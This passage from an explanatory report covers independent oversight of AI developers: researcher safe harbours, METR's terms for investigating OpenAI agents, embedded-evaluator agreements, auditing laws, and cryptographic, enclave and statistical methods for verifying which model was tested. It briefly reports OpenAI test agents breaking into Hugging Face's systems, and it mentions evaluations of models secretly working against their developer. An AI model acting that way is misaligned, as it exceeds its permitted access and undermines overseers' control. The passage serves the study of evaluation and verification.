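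This addresses the worry about lawsuits well, because a court can look back at what someone did. It helps less with account bans, because the company has to act when it can see only the prompt. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance. Each body would use its own API keys, so the developer could trace misuse to it and hold it responsible. The University of Michigan had played a similar role in giving researchers independent access to Meta's data. Alternatively, the developer could enforce its usual rules and have independent reviewers hear appeals, though researchers would lose their accounts while they waited.

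In March 2024, most of the protection developers offered was for security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. The exception was OpenAI, which extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although the exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made their protection least reliable for researchers whose findings they most disliked. Among the seven developers surveyed, Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

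A safe harbour protects the access researchers already have but does not deepen it. Published weights protect access better, since a developer cannot suspend a copy on someone else's computer. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its early 2025 tests of two DeepSeek models as having no company involvement, and its tests of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same months as partnerships.

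### What METR could see and say at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another non-profit, and joined under a contract with METR.

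OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine. It excluded an earlier set of incidents during training, its own inquiry, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They first had two days on the premises. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied more and invited them back twice, bringing their time on site to six days.

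The three people would each have had to read more than 70 very long transcripts a day to get through all 1,300 in six days. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. More time might have improved the report as much as more access would have.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free API credits and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Such credits pay for experiments and leave no profit, so they create a weaker incentive than a consulting fee, but they make the work dependent on the developer's goodwill.

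OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. They also stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. This gives readers more than METR's 2025 post did, because people who had seen the removed material told them how much it mattered.

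Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They say these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. UK AISI works under the same pressure, which refusing a fee does not remove.

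According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would need access to every model involved, complete transcripts or the environments to reconstruct the incident, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to find out which parts contributed.

### The promise to embed evaluators

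On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator inside the company could follow a model through training and question the people who made it, instead of receiving a nearly finished one a week or two before release.

The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could say. Both wanted significant control over publication because they worried about their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed its agreements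 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Like an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture | Similar to the second tier |
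| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant data, monitoring systems, and staff whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's terms with Anthropic give it the most freedom to publish of these arrangements. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, and METR can tell readers when it thinks a redaction is unjustified. METR still cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models, more than three years after OpenAI refused to disclose GPT-4's. Anthropic also decides which evaluators belong in which tier, and a company with that power could give one respected evaluator wide freedom while tightly restricting the rest.

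Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, seems to conflict with the spirit of that rule. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Accenture will do the work through Faculty, its AI business. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but the studies of financial auditors found that the prospect of selling other services was enough to lower the quality of the auditors' work.

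ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a different job for each of OpenAI's four assessors. Apollo examines whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR looks at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies the models' internals during training. Its work seems closer to consultancy than to audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

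The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of what Altman had promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, was harsher. Its article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may interview. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be narrower than the kind METR had proposed in October.

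The criticism about interviews is the most serious, given what happened when managers screened interviews for PricewaterhouseCoopers. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, which is better than no disclosure, but they might never see an employee's warning.

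Employees may also hesitate to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties. Such fear would make even unrestricted interviews less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

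By late November 2026, Anthropic had largely kept its promise for one evaluator. OpenAI had begun something valuable, but it fell short of employee-like access. OpenAI's terms with Apollo are better than those METR accepted in 2025, because an unfavourable result is no longer enough reason to cut a passage.

Even independent testers' results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the settings tested, a limit that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research described to NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

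### What a law can add

None of these arrangements gives testers the fourth power, access that the company has no right to refuse. Only a law can grant it. A developer can decline to renew an agreement, and the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for an external auditor or evaluator, is voluntary.

Other industries show that this is possible. In Raji and colleagues' survey, inspections of American nursing homes come close to combining all four powers. The regulator selects and pays the inspectors, who examine every home repeatedly and do not need its goodwill to return. They see clinical records, interview people and disclose their results.

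Illinois will require developers to have annual audits from 2028, but that duty does not give any particular auditor a right of access. If developers still choose and pay their auditors, the problems seen at the emissions-testing stations may recur. Lawmakers have used "independent" loosely before. Raji and colleagues point out that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act applied the term to auditors chosen and paid by the company being audited.

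California's registry of auditors addresses a different weakness, the lack of an agreed test of who is qualified to audit. Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every scheme they surveyed where the audited company picks and pays a third-party auditor. Accreditation gives auditors something to lose if they are careless or too friendly with the company. Being on a register does not by itself give an auditor access to a developer's systems or the right to publish.

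The European Commission has the strongest claim to access. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act to check a company's compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or by other means, including to source code, and can appoint independent experts, whom the developer does not choose or pay. The Commission can decide what to examine within those two purposes. Its power to publish is its weakest, because the Act requires it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

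## Can a developer prove a claim about a model without releasing it?

Readers of an outside test report have to trust that the testers ran the tests as described. They also have to trust the developer, because nobody outside the company can confirm that the model it deployed is the one that was tested. Independent testers with deep access reduce the first problem but not the second.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), published before GPT-4 existed, defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. Two of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI. The definition does not require certainty, and it allows many kinds of evidence. The paper classed audits, red-teaming and rewards for reported flaws as institutional mechanisms, and most of the promises made in 2023 were of this kind. It also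 called for software and hardware mechanisms, including security features in AI chips. Several such methods now exist, at least as prototypes, and each would let outsiders check part of a claim while the developer keeps the weights private.

### Fixing the weights with a published hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string, or to recover a model's weights from their string.

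A developer could publish the hash of a model's weights on the day of release. It could not later pass off different weights as the ones it had released, because their hash would not match. If testers published the hash of the weights they had tested, a regulator who later obtained the file from the company's servers could check whether it had the same hash. This costs almost nothing, works for a model of any size, and does not require trusting the developer for the comparison itself.

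The hash alone does not show which file produced a given answer, since a company could publish the hash of one model and serve another. Chen and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's labels when they measured the drift in GPT-4's answers. Published hashes would have given them more precise labels, but no proof that the API was running the matching file. A hash also does not show how much a model has changed, because storing the weights at slightly lower precision alters it as completely as replacing the whole model. The more elaborate methods start from a hash or something like it.

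### Proving which data trained the model

Schmidt and Bender wanted to know what text GPT-4 had learned from, and a company could answer that question falsely. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how a verifier might catch the lie. The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training, consisting of the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The verifier could repeat the entire training, but that would cost as much as the original. Choi and colleagues propose cheaper checks:

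1. Before training, the developer hashes the dataset and uses the result to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one text would reshuffle everything, so the developer cannot easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
2. The verifier looks for short-term memorisation. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades.
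3. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for suspicious jumps.
4. The verifier retrains a few segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones. Small differences are acceptable because the hardware itself introduces some noise.

The second check uses a simple score:

M(d, W) = (average loss on texts kept out of training) − (loss on text d)

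Here W is a checkpoint, and a lower loss means a better prediction. If the developer trained on d in a given segment, the score should jump at the checkpoint that follows that segment.

The fourth check depends on sampling. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier retrains n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the segments are false and the verifier retrains 50, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If only 1% are false, the chance drops to 39%. These figures illustrate sampling and are not published results. They assume that there are many segments and that retraining always exposes a false one.

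Choi and colleagues tried their checks on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They then faked training transcripts. When they joined the start of one training run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. Secret additions were harder to find, because a verifier cannot test for memorisation of unknown texts. But when the researchers added 5% extra data from GitHub, a code-sharing site, to a single segment, the movement of the weights looked suspicious and retraining confirmed the addition.

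The new checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training if the verifier samples 1% of the data, and retraining segments adds more. The largest model in the experiments was a one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model. The method can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, which might be enough to plant a backdoor. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, so it could not cover the usual training on human feedback.

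The method also requires a good deal of trust. The developer has to show the verifier its data, weights and code, and the public has to believe the verifier's report. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which considered an earlier form of the idea, expected developers to hesitate for commercial reasons. Later that year, *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* found that developers typically made general, unverifiable claims about their data instead of using such tools.

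A proof that hides the data and the weights would remove the need for a trusted verifier. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports progress towards such proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The proof for the largest model took about 131 seconds, but it covered a challenge of only 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of any real training run.

### Proving a score while keeping the weights secret

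A zkSNARK is a mathematical proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. Anyone can check it, usually much faster than they could repeat the computation, and it does not reveal the secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the technique to test scores, with the model's weights as the secret input.

The developer first translates the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of the model's arithmetic is correct. It then runs the model on the test and makes a proof for each answer. Each proof includes the hash of the weights, so a reader can confirm that the same weights produced every answer and count how many were right. To keep the answers private, the developer can add a proof that reveals only the score.

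The same technique could show that the model in service is the one that was tested. The developer would send each reply at once, and a customer who doubted it could then challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with the published hash. Customers would not need to challenge every reply, because a developer that often substituted another model would probably fail at least one of a few random challenges.

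In 2024, proving a model's output this way was far too slow for a large language model. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes, to prove one step of nanoGPT, a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters. A language model needs one such step for every token it writes. Their largest model was an image generator's decoder with just over one million parameters. GPT-3 has 700,000 times as many parameters as their nanoGPT, so if proving time grew in proportion, proving a single GPT-3 token would take about 60 years.

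Specialised systems have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed the 2024 system zkLLM at 388 seconds for a seven-billion-parameter model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system from MoonMath.ai that proves thousands of tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in a minute and a half. The largest demonstration was FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and published on 2 November 2026.

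| System | Model | Parameters | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes per inference |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion work on any one token | 110 tokens per second |

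The speeds are only roughly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and their proofs cover different things. For example, by default a FlashProve proof covers one generated token per request, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that making the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally. Each proof was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Someone checking a safety test with 1,000 answers would therefore download about 19 gigabytes of proofs and need nearly five hours to check them, which is slow but feasible.

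With these proofs, readers don't have to trust the developer or a human auditor, but they still have to trust the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical arguments, to prove that the protocol is secure, but warned that its paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the code people run may not match exactly.

A more basic difficulty is that the proofs describe a slightly different model from the one customers use. Companies run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests a computer handles at once. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the FlashProve team examined 192 replies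 from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. An honest company could therefore fail a strict check. FlashProve also offers a looser check, but it gives a dishonest company more room to make changes.

A company could solve this by serving everyone the whole-number version, as Solberg proposes. On two of the three models he tested, that version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But Sable's proofs, unlike FlashProve's, gradually reveal the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model.

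Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, instead leaves the company's normal service unchanged. The company records each computation and later proves randomly chosen parts of it, allowing for rounding. Under the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. Song, an independent researcher, reports a time of 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

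FlashProve is the closest to a trial at frontier scale, but it used Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. As of late November 2026, no proof of this kind is publicly known for a closed frontier model. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use the system.

### Running the test on secure hardware

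Secure hardware is much faster than a mathematical proof, but it requires trust in the company that makes it. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The hardware holds a secret key from its maker and uses it to sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which software is running inside.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test that runs inside an enclave. The developer and the auditor first check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running the agreed software. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and test code, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that links the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score. This record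 goes into a public log. When the model goes into service, another enclave loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in the log. Each reply can then carry a signed statement that it came from the tested model.

This design would help UK AISI, which has had to trust companies not to log the tests it runs on their computers. In an enclave, the developer's staff should be unable to read the test questions.

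The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight to fit the enclave, which ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. At those speeds, a thousand answers of 500 tokens each would take about three days in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes on the GPU.

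The paper reports that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but its own prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, give a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the same test on ordinary processors without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

The signed score also applies only to the compressed model, so an auditor would need a separate argument to extend it to the original. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

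Anyone who relies on the result has to trust Amazon, which made the secure hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would let readers choose which maker to trust, but it would also put the weights at more risk, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Song adds that the method works only on particular chips, and not on some that companies use for AI, such as Google's TPUs.

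Frontier developers have some interest in the technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on using it to protect the company's weights and its users' data, not to prove test results. No attested safety test of a closed frontier model has been made public.

### Testing from outside which model an API serves

Customers can look for substitutions without any help from the developer beyond ordinary access. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare an API's answers with answers from a reference model. Answers vary at random, so the tester collects several to each prompt from both sources. She then computes a distance between the two sets:

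D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two answers from the API, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. As an invented example, suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but a reference answer and an API answer match at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the sources were identical, all three averages would be about 12 and D would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the result, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often D is at least as large.

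With about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration, such as lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect, except within the Llama family. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One or two of these could be false alarms. Each check cost less than a dollar.

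Closed models are harder to test because outsiders don't have the weights to use as a reference. A tester can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones, which would reveal a later change but not whether the company was serving the right model to begin with. To check a reseller, a tester can compare its answers with those from the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this and found that one reseller's GPT-5 gave measurably different answers from the official one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a newer low-cost test and reports trying it on 16 models, including members of the Claude and GPT families. Identity tests are the only method here that outsiders have used on closed frontier models, which they can do because the developer need not take part. But a test that assumes the official API is genuine cannot detect whether the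 developer itself is serving the wrong model.

Outside evaluators are better placed than customers to check whether a released model is the one that was tested. If UK AISI kept a few hundred answers from its test of an unreleased model, it could compare them with answers from the public API after launch. Both sets would have to be produced with the same settings, filters and hidden instructions, or a difference between them might have nothing to do with the weights.

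A determined company could still evade such a comparison. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers who substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, or who recognise test questions and send those to the genuine model. A match is therefore weaker evidence than a valid cryptographic proof. *Real Money, Fake Models* also cautions that passing the test does not prove a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts tried.

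### A proved score on a poor test

Hashes, proofs and attestations can establish which model someone tested and what it scored, but not whether the test measured safety well. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

A developer could also run a hundred tests and publish proofs only for the ones that went well, which would give a false overall impression even though every proof was valid. To prevent this, someone else would have to choose the tests, or the developer would have to announce them in advance and report every result.

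The product a customer uses may also include filters, hidden instructions and connected tools. These can make the same weights safer or more dangerous, but a hash of the weights doesn't cover them. Song would include the hidden instructions in the published commitment, but not separate models such as external classifiers, unless the company commits to them individually.

Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2020 that "not all important claims admit verification". For example, a proof could have shown that one version of GPT-4 failed ARC's tasks, but not that the model could not replicate on its own.
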